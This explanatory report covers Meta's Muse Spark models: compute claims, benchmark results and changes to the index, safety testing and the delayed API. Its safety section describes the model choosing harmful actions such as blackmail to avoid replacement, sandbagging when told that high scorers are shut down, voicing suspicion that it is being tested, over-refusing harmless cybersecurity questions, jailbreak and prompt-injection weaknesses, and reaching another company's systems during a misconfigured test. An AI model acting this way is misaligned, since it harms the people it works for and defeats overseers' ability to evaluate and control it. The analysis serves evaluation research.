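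Outside tests support the claim that the first Muse Spark used relatively few tokens to reason. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same benchmarks on models from many companies, reports in *Muse Spark* (2026) that the model produced 58 million output tokens over the firm's whole set of tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview produced about the same number, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced 120 million and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 157 million.

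Later versions used more tokens in testing. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* lists 123 million tokens for that version at its highest setting, almost twice the median for comparable models. The tests had changed by then and included more long tasks, so the figure does not show that the model used twice as many tokens as before on the same questions.

Meta's Thinking mode follows a single chain of reasoning, while its Contemplating mode has several agents work on a problem at once to avoid the longer wait that comes with longer reasoning. The agents propose solutions, refine them and combine the results, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Meta claims better results for a similar wait, but the mode uses more computation. Four agents that each reason for 30 seconds keep the user waiting little longer than one agent would, but they use about four times as much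 computation.

Meta has published much less about Muse Spark than about Llama 4. It has not disclosed the model's parameter count, architecture, training data or most of its training methods. Meta calls the model "small and fast by design", but outsiders cannot check this. They don't know whether Muse Spark is smaller than Llama 4 Maverick or only smaller than the models Meta planned to build next.

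Published descriptions also differ on which inputs the model accepts. *Life After Llama* includes speech, whereas Artificial Analysis lists only text and images.

### What "less compute" means

Meta wrote that its new methods can reach the same capabilities as Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute", meaning less than a tenth as much. The claim is about training compute, so it does not mean that Muse Spark answers questions ten times faster or at a tenth of the cost.

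The figure rests on a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's performance to the amount of computation in its training. In a common form, the model's prediction error L depends on the number of arithmetic operations C:

L(C) = E + A / C^b

E is the error that no amount of training removes, and researchers estimate E, A and b from real training runs. Large runs are expensive, so they train a series of small models, fit the curve to the results and extend it. A better training method produces a lower curve, meaning a model needs fewer operations to reach a given level of performance. Meta fitted such a curve to small models trained with its new method and compared the operations needed to reach a set level of performance with the number Maverick needed.

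This comparison measures the quality of the method. Meta may still have used as much computation on Muse Spark as on Maverick, or more, because Muse Spark is far more capable. The comparison comes from the pretraining section of Meta's post, so it presumably leaves out reinforcement learning, which can also require a lot of computation. If Maverick performs better than all of the small test models, the estimated saving depends on extending the curve beyond the data, and small differences in the exponent b can change the estimate considerably.

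Maverick is also hard to compare against because it was trained partly on the outputs of Behemoth, a much larger model. It is debatable whether Behemoth's training should count towards Maverick's total, and Meta does not discuss this in its post. Meta also says Muse Spark is much more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison, which have only been pretrained. That would be more impressive than beating its own disappointing predecessor, but Meta gives no figure for it in the text.

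The following example uses invented numbers to show how training can take less compute while answers take more. It relies on the rule of thumb that a model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it produces.

| Invented example | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute to reach the same test score | 100 units | 8 units |
| Active parameters | 20 billion | 20 billion |
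| Tokens per answer, including reasoning | 200 | 1,600 |
| Operations per answer | 8 trillion | 64 trillion |
| Time per answer at 100 tokens a second | 2 seconds | 16 seconds |

The new model takes less than a tenth of the training compute, but each answer takes eight times as much computation and eight times as long because the model reasons before it replies. A better training method can also reduce the computation per answer if the company uses it to build a smaller model that is just as good. In the example, cutting the active parameters to 5 billion would reduce the operations per answer to 16 trillion, still twice the old figure. Meta may have made this kind of trade with Muse Spark, but nobody outside the company can calculate the result without knowing the model's size.

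A summary on daily.dev, a news service for programmers, confuses the two kinds of saving by crediting the tenfold one to thought compression, which shortens the reasoning in an answer. *Life After Llama* correctly describes the tenfold saving as one in training. Meta credits that saving to changes in architecture, optimization and data.

### The scores in April

After the Maverick affair, it matters who ran each test. The table compares Muse Spark's main results in April 2026 with those of the best competing models for which Kahn, *Life After Llama* or Artificial Analysis gives a figure.

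| Benchmark | Muse Spark | Competitors | Muse Spark's score measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 89.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.3%, GPT-5.4 92.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 92.7% | Meta |
| HealthBench Hard (health conversations) | 42.8% | GPT-5.4 40.1% | Meta |
| DeepSearchQA (research on the web) | 74.8% | Claude Opus 4.6 73.7% | Meta |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts and figures) | 86.4% | GPT-5.4 82.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.2% | Meta |
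| Humanity's Last Exam, Contemplating mode | 58% | No matching test | Meta |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Thinking mode | 39.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.7%, GPT-5.4 41.6% | Artificial Analysis |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 80.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.4% | Artificial Analysis |
| Coding Index | 47 | GPT-5.4 57, Gemini 3.1 Pro 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51 | Artificial Analysis |
| Intelligence Index | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 57, GPT-5.4 57, Claude Opus 4.6 53 | Artificial Analysis |

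Muse Spark ranked first only in Meta's own tests. In Artificial Analysis's tests, it came close to the best models but never beat all of them. This may have an innocent explanation, since companies naturally publish benchmarks that suit their models, and Meta had put particular effort into health and images. Meta also published results where Muse Spark lost, such as GPQA Diamond. But Muse Spark's lead on DeepSearchQA is only about one percentage point, too small to show that it is better at searching the web.

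Artificial Analysis ran the tests itself but depended on Meta for access, because the model had no public API. Outsiders therefore could not easily check that the firm had tested the same model that people used in the app. That kind of mismatch had been the problem with Maverick, though there is no sign that Meta repeated it. The later numbered versions had a public API, so anyone with access could test what Meta sold.

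Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines ten benchmarks into one number. Llama 4 Maverick scored 18 and Muse Spark scored 52, which ranked it fourth among the models of the time, just behind Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark was tested with reasoning, which Maverick doesn't have, so some of the 34-point gain comes from letting the new model reason before it answers.

The two results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, differ for a similar reason. Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% in Thinking mode, and Meta measured 58% with several agents in Contemplating mode. Web search or other tools probably account for part of the difference. besthub.dev's *What Makes Meta’s Muse Spark Model a Game-Changer in AI?* gives 50.2% for Contemplating mode without tools. The page is a weak source, but if the number is right, tools added about eight of the 18 points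 and the parallel agents most of the rest. Either way, it would be unfair to compare Meta's 58% with a competitor's score in an ordinary mode.

Meta named two weak spots, coding and long tasks done with little supervision. Independent tests showed the same weaknesses. Muse Spark scored ten points below GPT-5.4 on the Coding Index and also trailed the leaders on a test of command-line work. GDPval-AA tests office work and, like LMArena, rates models from judges' comparisons. Muse Spark scored 1427 there and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1648. On the usual chess scale, that gap means judges would prefer Muse Spark's work to Claude's about 22% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower still, at 1320, although it tied for first on the overall index.

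Meta's list of weaknesses left out Muse Spark's performance on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. According to daily.dev, Muse Spark scored 42.5 and its main competitors scored about 76. None of these weaknesses would trouble someone who asks a pair of glasses about a restaurant, but they would matter more for an assistant that books the table.

### Later versions and a moving scale

Meta released three numbered updates in the summer. Muse Spark 1.1 came out on 9 July, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) lists improvements in coding, in understanding images and in using tools and computers. The model could now take in video, and its limit on input at one time rose from 262,000 tokens to about a million.

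Meta said its Muse Spark 1.1 update surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). However, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) placed the update level with GPT-5.4 on the overall index, nine points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.4 was already on the market when the first Muse Spark appeared. The update did rank third on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

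Version 1.2, released in August, improved mainly at office work. Its GDPval-AA rating rose by 260 points to 1631, the fifth highest at the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). Version 1.3 followed on 2 September. At its highest setting, which was at first available only to Meta's partners, it scored 62 on the index, behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

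By November, the same model at the same setting was listed at 37 because Artificial Analysis had revised the index several times, not because the model had become worse.

| Date in 2026 | Index version | Model | Score | Highest score on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | 4.0 | Muse Spark | 52 | 57 |
| 10 July | 4.1 | Muse Spark, restated | 43 | 60 |
| 10 July | 4.1 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 |
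| 5 August | 4.1 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 61 |
| 2 September | 4.1.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 62 | 66 |
| September | 4.3 | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 48 | 53 |
| November | 5.0.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 37 | 65 |

The April score of 52 and the November score of 37 are therefore not comparable. Muse Spark's newest version scored 15 points lower than the original had in April, though it was much stronger. By July, the original's score had already fallen from 52 to 43, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* later estimated it at 31 on version 4.3.2 of the index. Sebastian Raschka, who displays the index on his website, stores the date with each set of scores for this reason.

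The June 2026 revision of the index shows how a model can lose points without changing. In April the index included a test in which the model acts as a telecom company's support agent, and Muse Spark scored 92%. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with a harder banking test, on which even Muse Spark 1.1 scored only about 25%. The firm also gave more weight to tasks that a model carries out as an agent, the area where Meta had admitted a weakness, and removed an instruction-following test because the best models all did so well that it no longer separated them.

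Muse Spark's 89.5% on GPQA Diamond had looked a little weak in April. Artificial Analysis (2026) also dropped that benchmark in September, because the leading models had almost no room left to improve on it.

The largest revision, version 5, came on 27 October. It added tests of scientific work on a computer and of whether the maintainers of a software project would accept a model's code. It also removed GDPval-AA and SciCode, two tests on which Muse Spark had recently done well. Artificial Analysis (2026) says the changes bring the index closer to real use and base most of it on private questions, which companies cannot train on. The firm now also publishes a separate Progress Index, which uses a single continuous scale so that scores can be compared over time.

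Changing the tests also changed the gaps between models. On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Muse Spark 1.3 at 48. On version 5, GPT-6 Astra rose to 57 and Muse Spark 1.3 fell to 37, so the gap between them grew from five points to 20. The larger gap probably reflects both a real weakness that the old tests missed and the heavy weight the new ones give to work that most people never ask of an assistant.

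Newer competitors then moved further ahead. In mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points (Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). GPT-6.2 Astra was second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Muse Spark 1.3 was below the median of 44 for models in its price range and only a point above Muse Ember, Meta's smallest model. Artificial Analysis now marks Muse Spark 1.3 as outdated and recommends Meta's newer Muse Wonder instead.

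### Which scores matter for a question about a photo

Most of these benchmarks barely measure how well a model can name a building for a tourist. The Intelligence Index tests models mainly in written English, and Artificial Analysis measures visual reasoning and speech separately. A model can gain several points by writing better software without improving its answers about buildings.

MMMU-Pro, which Artificial Analysis ran, is closer to how people use the glasses. Its 1,730 multiple-choice questions combine images with knowledge of an academic subject, and Muse Spark came second among all the models the firm had tested. This is good evidence that the model can combine visual information with subject knowledge. But the test provides clear pictures and ten possible answers, while a wearer's photo may be blurred or badly framed, and the wearer's question comes without answer choices. The charts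 in CharXiv are even less like a street scene.

Meta's post also mentions strong results on entity recognition and localization, which means naming the things in a picture and saying where they are. Wearers use these abilities most, but the text of the post gives no scores for them.

HealthBench Hard is relevant to questions about food and exercise, which Meta often uses as examples. But it tests written conversations, and a grader checks each reply against a list of points that a good answer should cover. A detailed reply can cover many points, whereas Meta wants replies on the glasses to be short. DeepSearchQA might matter for questions about opening hours or current events, if the wearer is willing to wait for a long search.

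A less prominent but possibly more important result is that the updates made Muse Spark much more willing to decline to answer, though not more knowledgeable. AA-Omniscience, one of the tests in the index, uses factual questions to measure whether a model guesses or admits it doesn't know the answer. The original Muse Spark guessed wrongly on 73% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with 38% for version 1.1 and 28% for version 1.2. Per 100 questions, the original gave roughly 45 correct and 40 wrong answers, version 1.1 gave 41 correct and 22 wrong, and version 1.2 gave 38 correct and 17 wrong.

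This is a good trade-off on glasses, because a wearer who hears "I'm not sure" can take out a phone, but has no reason to after a confident wrong answer. A model's overall ranking doesn't show how often it guesses. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the whole index in November, but guessed on 59% of such questions in a slightly revised version of the test.

It is not clear how much wearers benefited. The glasses that got Muse Spark in May and June must have started with an earlier version than 1.1, which came out in July. Meta may have updated them since, but its May announcement refers only to "Muse Spark".

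Speed is the other problem with applying these scores to the glasses. In Artificial Analysis's test through Meta's API, version 1.1 took about 21 seconds to begin its answer. Version 1.3 took about 10 seconds at its second-highest setting and 30 at its highest. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader in November, took almost four minutes. The whole exchange in Lumos took up to five seconds. An assistant on glasses almost certainly has to use less reasoning than the ranked models.

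*Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that developers can choose how much reasoning version 1.1 does, from none to very high. Meta has not said which setting the glasses use. This setting makes a large difference to other models' scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 5 of the index at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol varied by 20 points.

The loss is probably smaller for simple questions about photos than for the long tasks in the index. Naming a town hall depends mostly on recognizing it, so another 20 seconds of thinking won't help much if the model doesn't recognize it. Finding a bus on a photographed timetable that reaches the station before six takes several steps, so a quick answer is more likely to be wrong.

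## What the safety tests of Muse Spark found

A model that gives better answers can also be more helpful to someone who wants to do harm. Meta therefore tested whether Muse Spark could assist with weapons or cyberattacks, whether it lied or cheated, and how easily people could get around its rules. The results are in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, twenty days after the model appeared in the Meta AI app and two weeks before the rollout on the glasses began.

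### How Meta decides whether to release a model

Meta judged the results by its own rules. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers three areas of catastrophic risk:

- **Chemical and biological:** a model helps people make or use such weapons.
- **Cybersecurity:** a model helps people break into networks, find and exploit flaws in popular software, or commit fraud on a large scale.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system, and have no feasible way to regain that ability.

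For each area, Meta describes threat scenarios, such as a small group with little skill carrying out a complex chemical procedure. It then tests how much the model would contribute and assigns one of three ratings.

| Rating before safeguards | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not contribute substantially to any threat scenario | Meta can release it |
| High | Releasing the model could contribute substantially to a threat scenario | Meta releases it only with tested safeguards that lower the risk to moderate |
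| Critical | Even developing the model further could contribute substantially, or its release would be the essential factor in a scenario and safeguards could not prevent this | Meta restricts access to the weights and continues development only if the risk is acceptable |

Meta rates the model without safeguards, adds safeguards, tests them and then assesses the remaining risk. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk assign the rating and decide on release. Wang also heads the laboratory that built Muse Spark and supervises the director. Legal and compliance teams take part and Meta's board has oversight, but the framework does not require anyone outside the company to agree.

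The framework gives example thresholds for BioTIER, a set of 501 requests about dangerous biology. The product must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when the requests use common tricks to get past its rules.

Meta adopted this version on 7 April 2026, the day before it announced Muse Spark. Meta calls it more rigorous than the 2025 version, and in some ways it is. It adds loss of control, commits Meta to publishing safety reports and makes a high rating easier to reach, since a model now only has to contribute substantially to a threat scenario, not uniquely enable it. Muse Spark, which Meta rated as high risk without safeguards, might therefore not have received that rating under the old rules. But the new version also drops Meta's bluntest commitment, changing the consequence of a high rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

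### What the model could do without safeguards

The high rating was for chemical and biological risk. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in laboratory work with viruses. That is well above the experts' baseline and about the same as GPT-5.4's score. Llama 4 Maverick scored only 26.1%, so the new model on Meta's glasses is much more capable in this respect than the one it replaced.

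Doctors and researchers also need the knowledge an attacker would use, so a high score on a test of that knowledge does not prove that a model would help an attacker. Meta and the firm Faculty therefore wrote 44 tasks about steps where an attacker would probably get stuck without help. Experts wrote a scoring guide for each task, and a response that earned at least half the points counted as "possibly enabling". Muse Spark reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks about planning and other practical matters. Meta tested a version without the usual safety training and added prompts to suppress the remaining refusals. The model had no internet access or other tools, so a product with them could have done better.

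These results are hard to interpret because the experts disagreed about what score would matter in the real world. A leading open-weight model did about as well, with 8, 9 and 12 tasks. People who can run that model already have similar help, which reduces the danger that Muse Spark adds. But Meta AI is much easier to use than a downloaded model, and some of the threat scenarios involve people with little skill.

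Meta rated Muse Spark's cybersecurity risk as moderate. On Cybench, a set of puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text, Muse Spark solved 65.4% on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. In Meta's tests, it solved 70% of isolated challenges but completed none of the ten attacks that required moving through several machines, although it could carry out many of the steps.

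Loss of control also received a moderate rating, partly because Muse Spark was not good enough at AI research to speed it up dangerously. It won a medal in 15.8% of its attempts at a set of machine learning competitions, far below the 60% that Meta considers a warning sign. It had 24 hours for each task but stopped after about four hours on average.

Muse Spark did much worse on Agentic Misalignment than on the other tests in this area. In this test, the model manages a fictional company's email and learns that the company will replace it or change its goals. It can prevent this only by doing something harmful, such as blackmail. Muse Spark acted harmfully in 47.7% of 234 scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 51%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

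The framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable rate on this test. Muse Spark's rate was just below that, with a margin of error that extends above it. However, the limit applies only to models that first reach certain skill levels. Meta also pointed out that Muse Spark was not working as an autonomous agent in Meta AI, and said it was trying to reduce the behaviour before any such use.

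### Refusals, honesty and attacks

With its safeguards, Meta AI refused 98% of the BioTIER requests, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 and far more than GPT-5.4. It refused 99.4% of the requests in Meta's own test about chemical weapons. When Meta disguised the BioTIER requests in five standard ways, the refusal rate stayed between 92.6% and 99.2%. These rates are all far above the framework's minimums.

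The safeguards also block harmless questions. The model alone refused 11% of harmless cybersecurity questions in chat, but Meta AI in its Instant mode refused 30.3%.

The other tests, listed below, mostly measured the model without the product's additional safeguards. Higher is better only for MASK.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
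| MASK | Honesty under pressure to lie | 89.1% | 90.3% | 83.4% | 44.1% |
| DeceptionBench | Deceptive answers | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 25.7% |
| ImpossibleBench | Cheating on coding tasks | 0% | 0% | 2.9% | 11.8% |
| Cyber Misuse | Successful attempts to get help with cyberattacks | 9.0% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| StrongREJECT v2 | Successful jailbreaks on other forbidden subjects | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
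| AgentHarm | Compliance with harmful tasks of several steps | 26.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
| AgentDojo | Successful prompt injections, first attempt | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |

ImpossibleBench tests for reward hacking, getting a good score in a way the developer did not intend. The model has to make a program pass a faulty test. It can cheat by writing code that returns the expected number for that one case, or it can report that the test is wrong. Muse Spark never cheated in 100 attempts.

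A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets a model to break its rules. Muse Spark resisted single-message jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.4. It did worse against a program that kept up a conversation and changed its approach after each reply. The program succeeded 44.6% of the time, and Meta acknowledged this weakness. Outside human testers also found a handful of jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them before the launch.

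This matters for the high biological and chemical rating, because Meta tested refusals in that area against requests with fixed disguises, not against an attacker that adapts. Meta wrote that it would look into adaptive attacks in future. The 44.6% figure covers other subjects and leaves out the product's safeguards, some of which Meta keeps secret, so it does not mean that Meta AI would give out weapons instructions nearly half the time. But the evidence for the most important safeguards is weakest against adaptive attacks, which worked best elsewhere.

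In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Muse Spark was more vulnerable to these attacks than all three competitors in two public tests. Meta treated the results as a baseline for later products, because most of these attacks require a kind of access to the user's other software that Meta AI did not yet offer.

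### Evaluation awareness

Muse Spark often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways it can spoil a test. A model may deliberately perform badly to hide what it can do, which is called sandbagging, or it may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. Its *Scheming research* page reports that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness the organization had observed. The page gives no percentage, so the size of the difference from other models is unclear.

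Apollo's tests covered sabotage, sandbagging, and attempts by a model to escape oversight or copy itself elsewhere. In the scheming tests, the model has a task and comes across information showing that its goal conflicts with its developer's wishes. The tests measure whether it then acts covertly to reach the goal. According to Meta, Muse Spark seldom acted covertly in realistic settings but did so much more often when the instructions pushed it hard towards a goal. It often identified the scenarios as tests of its alignment, sometimes naming Apollo Research, and reasoned that it should therefore behave well.

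Meta then searched Muse Spark's reasoning in the company's own behaviour tests for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. In one DeceptionBench response, the model wrote, "This is a classic ethical dilemma prompt testing AI alignment." On average, it expressed at least some suspicion in 10.9% of its responses and clearly recognized the test in 3.9%. The rate of suspicion was about 36% on DeceptionBench and 12% on ImpossibleBench.

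Muse Spark flagged public tests as possible evaluations far more often than it flagged Meta's private ones. The detailed section of the report gives average rates of 17.6% for public tests and 1.0% for private ones, while the summary gives 19.8% and 2.0%. Muse Spark's training data may have included material about the public tests, or the private tests may be more realistic.

To find out whether suspicion affected the model's behaviour, Meta compared responses in which the model voiced suspicion with those in which it did not. Meta found a statistically significant difference in three tests.

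| Test | Measure | With voiced suspicion | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | Correctly declining to answer | 82% | 57% |
| CharXiv Missing Images | Inventing an answer about a missing image | 14% | 32% |
| IHEval | Following the right instructions when they conflict | 87% | 82% |

Muse Spark behaved better in all three when it suspected a test, but the suspicion may not have been the cause. An unanswerable question looks like a trick, so it may prompt the model both to mention a test and to decline to answer. Meta calls the analysis preliminary for this reason.

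Meta summarized the result as an effect in 3 of 20 evaluations. That makes the effect sound rarer than the data show, because the 20 include tests in which the model voiced no suspicion, so no comparison was possible. Meta made the comparison in ten, and some of those had too few suspicious responses to reveal much. For example, the test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, had three suspicious responses out of 1,319.

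Meta gave several reasons for releasing the model anyway. Meta found almost no evaluation awareness in the chemical and biological tests, where the highest rate was 2.1%. Muse Spark's scores on those tests were also similar to those of comparable models, which would be unlikely if it had been hiding much of its ability. And when Meta instructed Muse Spark to sandbag and not mention it in its reasoning, a monitoring program caught more than 90% of its successful attempts, with a false alarm rate below 5%.

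Meta found that the model did some sandbagging without being asked to. Meta told it that earlier versions had been shut down after showing too much expertise, and that the same would happen to any model above the safe level. Scores on the chemical and biological questions fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a significant drop in two of six question sets, while general knowledge scores did not change. In 15.2% of responses, the model reasoned about limiting what it showed. Apollo Research found a larger effect, underperformance of 32%, when it explained how the results would affect the model's release. Meta argued that such conditions are not typical of its real evaluations.

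### Whether the good results can be trusted

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves much the same outside it. Schoen, of Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In experiments on OpenAI's models, adding remarks such as "this might be a test" to the models' reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the models acted covertly. These experiments are better evidence than Meta's comparison that awareness of being tested changes behavior.

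The strongest counterargument rests on Meta's own numbers. On AbstentionBench, only 100 of the 1,178 responses contained suspicion of a test. Even if suspicion caused the entire difference between those responses and the rest, the overall score without it would have fallen only from about 59% to 57%. The same calculation changes the other two results by about one point or less. On DeceptionBench, the model was suspicious in more than a third of its responses, and it deceived in about 1% of those and 2% of the rest. On ImpossibleBench, it never cheated in the 88 attempts where it didn't mention a test.

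This reply works only if the model writes down its suspicions, and Meta accepts that it may not. If the model recognized the test without saying so in many of the responses that seemed unsuspecting, the comparison would understate the effect. Meta also acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

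Muse Spark does not seem to have been very good at recognizing tests. When Meta showed it test material and asked whether it was an evaluation, it recognized only 43%, about the same as GPT-5.4 and less than half of Gemini's 90%. Apollo's finding may therefore reflect how readily Muse Spark mentions tests more than how well it detects them. A model that is bad at telling tests from real use might also behave well in real use because it suspects a test, but this protection would disappear as the model got better at telling them apart.

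Evaluation awareness is a reason to doubt the model's good behaviour, but not its harmful actions in Agentic Misalignment, since a model that behaved better because it recognised the test would have avoided them. For dangerous skills, it is a reason to doubt low scores, so it doesn't undermine the high chemical and biological rating unless the correct rating was critical.

The moderate cybersecurity rating depends more on the model having done its best, but Meta's special tests for sandbagging focused on chemistry and biology. Artificial Analysis's ordinary coding tests give the rating some independent support, because Muse Spark also trailed its competitors there, where it had no obvious reason to hide its ability.

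How researchers count bad behaviour can matter as much as the model's awareness. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition of deception cut the rate of covert actions in one coding test from 57% to 2.1%. The LessWrong post *scheming evals mislead in both directions* argues that it is unsafe to report only a single score for scheming, because some errors are visible only to a person reading the transcripts. Both are good reasons to give less weight to small differences between models in Meta's tables.

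### Contemplating mode and Muse Spark 1.1

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, published separately on 3 June 2026, gives the multi-agent Contemplating mode the same ratings as the ordinary model. The mode did better on most of the biology tests but was somewhat less honest under pressure, scoring 82.5% on MASK compared with the ordinary model's 89.1%. Meta limited the mode to written chat without the user's own tools, and did not repeat the tests of multi-step cyberattacks because the mode could not carry out such attacks under those limits.

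Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* is dated 9 July 2026, the day Meta released the model in Meta AI and to outside developers. Meta could no longer rule out a high cybersecurity risk before safeguards. The chemical and biological risk rating remained high, and the loss-of-control rating remained moderate. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk in all three areas moderate or lower.

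| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, puzzles solved on the first attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| CyberGym, attacks on flaws in real software | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| CyScenarioBench, attacks with many steps | 0% | 0.5% |
| BioTIER, dangerous requests refused | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| StrongREJECT v2, successful jailbreaks | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, successful prompt injections | 11.9% | 0.7% |
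| MASK, honesty under pressure | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment, harmful actions | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| Situational awareness | 29.3% | 55.1% |

Version 1.1's higher cybersecurity rating reflects both the model's skill and developers' ability to connect it to their own tools, which is the use Meta assessed. The model still did poorly at long attacks, scoring 0.5% on a test where GPT-5.5 scored 26%.

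Meta greatly reduced the weaknesses it had acknowledged in April, but the improvement against jailbreaks is smaller than a comparison of the two main reports suggests. The original model's rate on StrongREJECT v2 is 44.6% in the April report and 25.2% in the July report, so Meta presumably changed the test or the scoring. The fall from 25.2% to 0.5% is still very large.

Even a low success rate matters because attackers can try again. In a prompt injection contest run by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate for a single attempt fell from 6.1% against the old model to 0.3% against the new one. If each attempt had an independent chance of working, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded about 47% of the time against the old model and 3% against the new one.

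The fall in harmful actions from 47.7% to 1.1% is the most striking result and one of the hardest to interpret. Meta had said it was working on this behaviour, so the training may have succeeded. But Agentic Misalignment is a public test, and the model's score for situational awareness, which measures how well it understands its own circumstances, almost doubled, so it may have become better at recognizing the scenario. Apollo Research raised the same question about leading models in July 2026, and reported that companies' use of reinforcement learning makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe will be rewarded.

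In August 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 reached another company's systems during a misconfigured test by Irregular, an outside evaluator. Because the test was set up wrongly, the incident was a failure of containment as well as of the model's behavior. It also shows the opposite danger to the one in Apollo's finding, that a model might mistake a real company's systems for part of a test. Meta promises in its framework to update a model's safety report promptly if the model is involved in a major incident.

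### What the tests cover on the glasses

The contents pages and scorecards of the three reports list no tests that were run on glasses, used spoken questions or dealt with bystanders. Some results should still apply to the glasses, because if software first turns the wearer's speech into text, the model receives a typed question much like those in the refusal tests. But wearers also send photos, and Meta wants shorter answers on the glasses. Either could change how the model responds. Meta used only questions without images in the refusal test based on the virology questions.

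Meta also checked whether Meta AI followed its rules on harmful content across languages and kinds of input and output, which may have included photos and speech. Meta did not publish the numbers.

Of the published tests, CharXiv Missing Images most closely resembles a failure that could happen on the glasses. The model has to answer a question about a chart it has not received. Muse Spark invented an answer 35% of the time, the lowest rate among the models Meta compared. Invented answers at that rate would still be a serious problem for a wearer whose photo failed to upload, particularly one who could not see what was in front of the camera.

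The public tests of prompt injection mostly hide instructions in material that a model gets from other software. On the glasses, instructions could also come from a poster or label in a photo, if the glasses pass the writing in it to the model as text, as Lumos does. These instructions could cause an assistant that only talks to give the wearer a false answer, and an assistant that can also send messages or buy things could do more damage.

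The framework mostly excludes bystanders because it covers only sudden or irreversible catastrophes. Meta leaves other harms to its ordinary reviews. The one privacy test in the April summary, CIMemories, measures whether a model reveals facts about its own user in the wrong setting. Muse Spark revealed 78.3% of these facts in at least one setting where it should not have, compared with 5.1% for GPT-5.4. That is a poor result, but it does not show what the model would do if a wearer looked at a stranger and asked who it was.

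Meta's framework requires a new report if a change, such as adding camera or voice input, makes a model materially more capable in one of the three risk areas. The Meta AI app already accepted photos and speech, so Meta could reasonably treat the glasses as another way to reach the same assistant. That is probably right for weapons and cyberattacks, but it leaves out most of what changes when people wear the camera in public.

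## The developer API promised for June and released in July

Meta began putting Muse Spark on its own glasses in May, but other companies could not download the model's weights and had to wait for an API to use it in their products. When Meta announced the model on 8 April, it opened a private preview of the API to "select users" and gave no date for everyone else (Meta, 2026).

Two days later, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, wrote on X that the API "will be coming soon". He said he was thrilled that so many developers wanted to try Muse Spark in their "agentic harnesses", meaning software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps.

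On 3 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the API several times. The fullest English summary of the report is PYMNTS's *Meta’s New AI Model in Limbo 2 Months After Release Pledge*. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, Meta first planned to release the API in April, around the same time as the model. Testing then revealed bugs, and Meta found it needed to build more infrastructure, so it moved the release to May and later to June. The summaries give no separate reason for the second delay.

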